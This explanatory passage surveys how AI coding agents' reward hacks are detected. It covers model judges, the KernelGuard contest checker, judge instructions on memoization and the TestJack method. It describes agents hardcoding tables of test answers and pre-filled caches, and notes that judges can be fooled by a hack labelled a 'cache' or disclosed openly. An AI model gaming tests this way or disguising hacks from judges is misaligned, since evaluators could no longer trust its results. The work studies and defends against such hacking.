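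The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single conversations and 63% when it could compare conversations. The score averages two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for harmless work, and both missed cases and false alarms lower each one. Random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly mixed set, so even 63% leaves plenty of errors. Judges sometimes excused a hack because the user had accepted it or the agent had described it openly. Calling a list of test answers a "cache" in a comment might mislead them in the same way.

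TRACE's list of hacks includes tables of answers to the visible tests and caches filled beforehand with expected results. It also includes repeatedly recalculating a value instead of caching it, so both caching and failing to cache can count as hacks. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the same judges three times, the verdicts always agreed for the category that includes tables of test answers, but only 57.1% of the time for the category that includes pre-filled caches. This suggests that caches are harder to judge, though their category also covers five other hacks, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

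KernelGuard checks entries in live contests for fast GPU code. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues combine rules written by experts, a check for run times that the hardware could not achieve, and a model judge. When the judge is very confident about a new kind of hack, they turn its finding into a rule, which takes less compute to run and is easier to inspect. The released software, *KernelGuard*, has a default mode and a strict mode, which catches more hacks and is meant for when someone will review the results.

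Over 32 days and three contests, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after the organisers introduced KernelGuard. The figures compare two periods, so other changes could account for part of the fall. Participants may also have stopped trying known tricks, which would be a success for the contest but little evidence of KernelGuard's accuracy. The figures also combine all kinds of hacks and don't show how many legitimate caches KernelGuard rejected.

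Whether a judge counts a cache as a hack may depend mostly on the judge's instructions. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, told their judge that memoization for efficiency is not a hack if it leaves the outputs unchanged, but that special treatment of particular inputs is. Gao and colleagues ban cached outputs because their benchmark measures speed. Both rules are reasonable for their purposes, but judges following them would reach different verdicts on the same memoized function.

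Researchers could measure judges' accuracy on caches directly by writing many sets of programs like the five partition programs, for different problems. They could specify whether each task measures speed and count the judges' errors separately for each kind of table. The results of the six checks would be evidence for the correct verdicts.

Another approach is to have a model write a test that proves the fault it reports. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent solutions that had passed a benchmark's tests and had it look for requirements they might violate. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the AI-written solution failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour being tested. Of 4,487 solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. Many of these failures were oversights, so 34.4% is not a rate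 of reward hacking.

Anyone can rerun a failed test, which they can't do with a judge's opinion. A test with the input 11 would expose the partition program that has only literals. But no correctness test could expose the program that has literals beside a correct general path, because it returns the right answer for every input.
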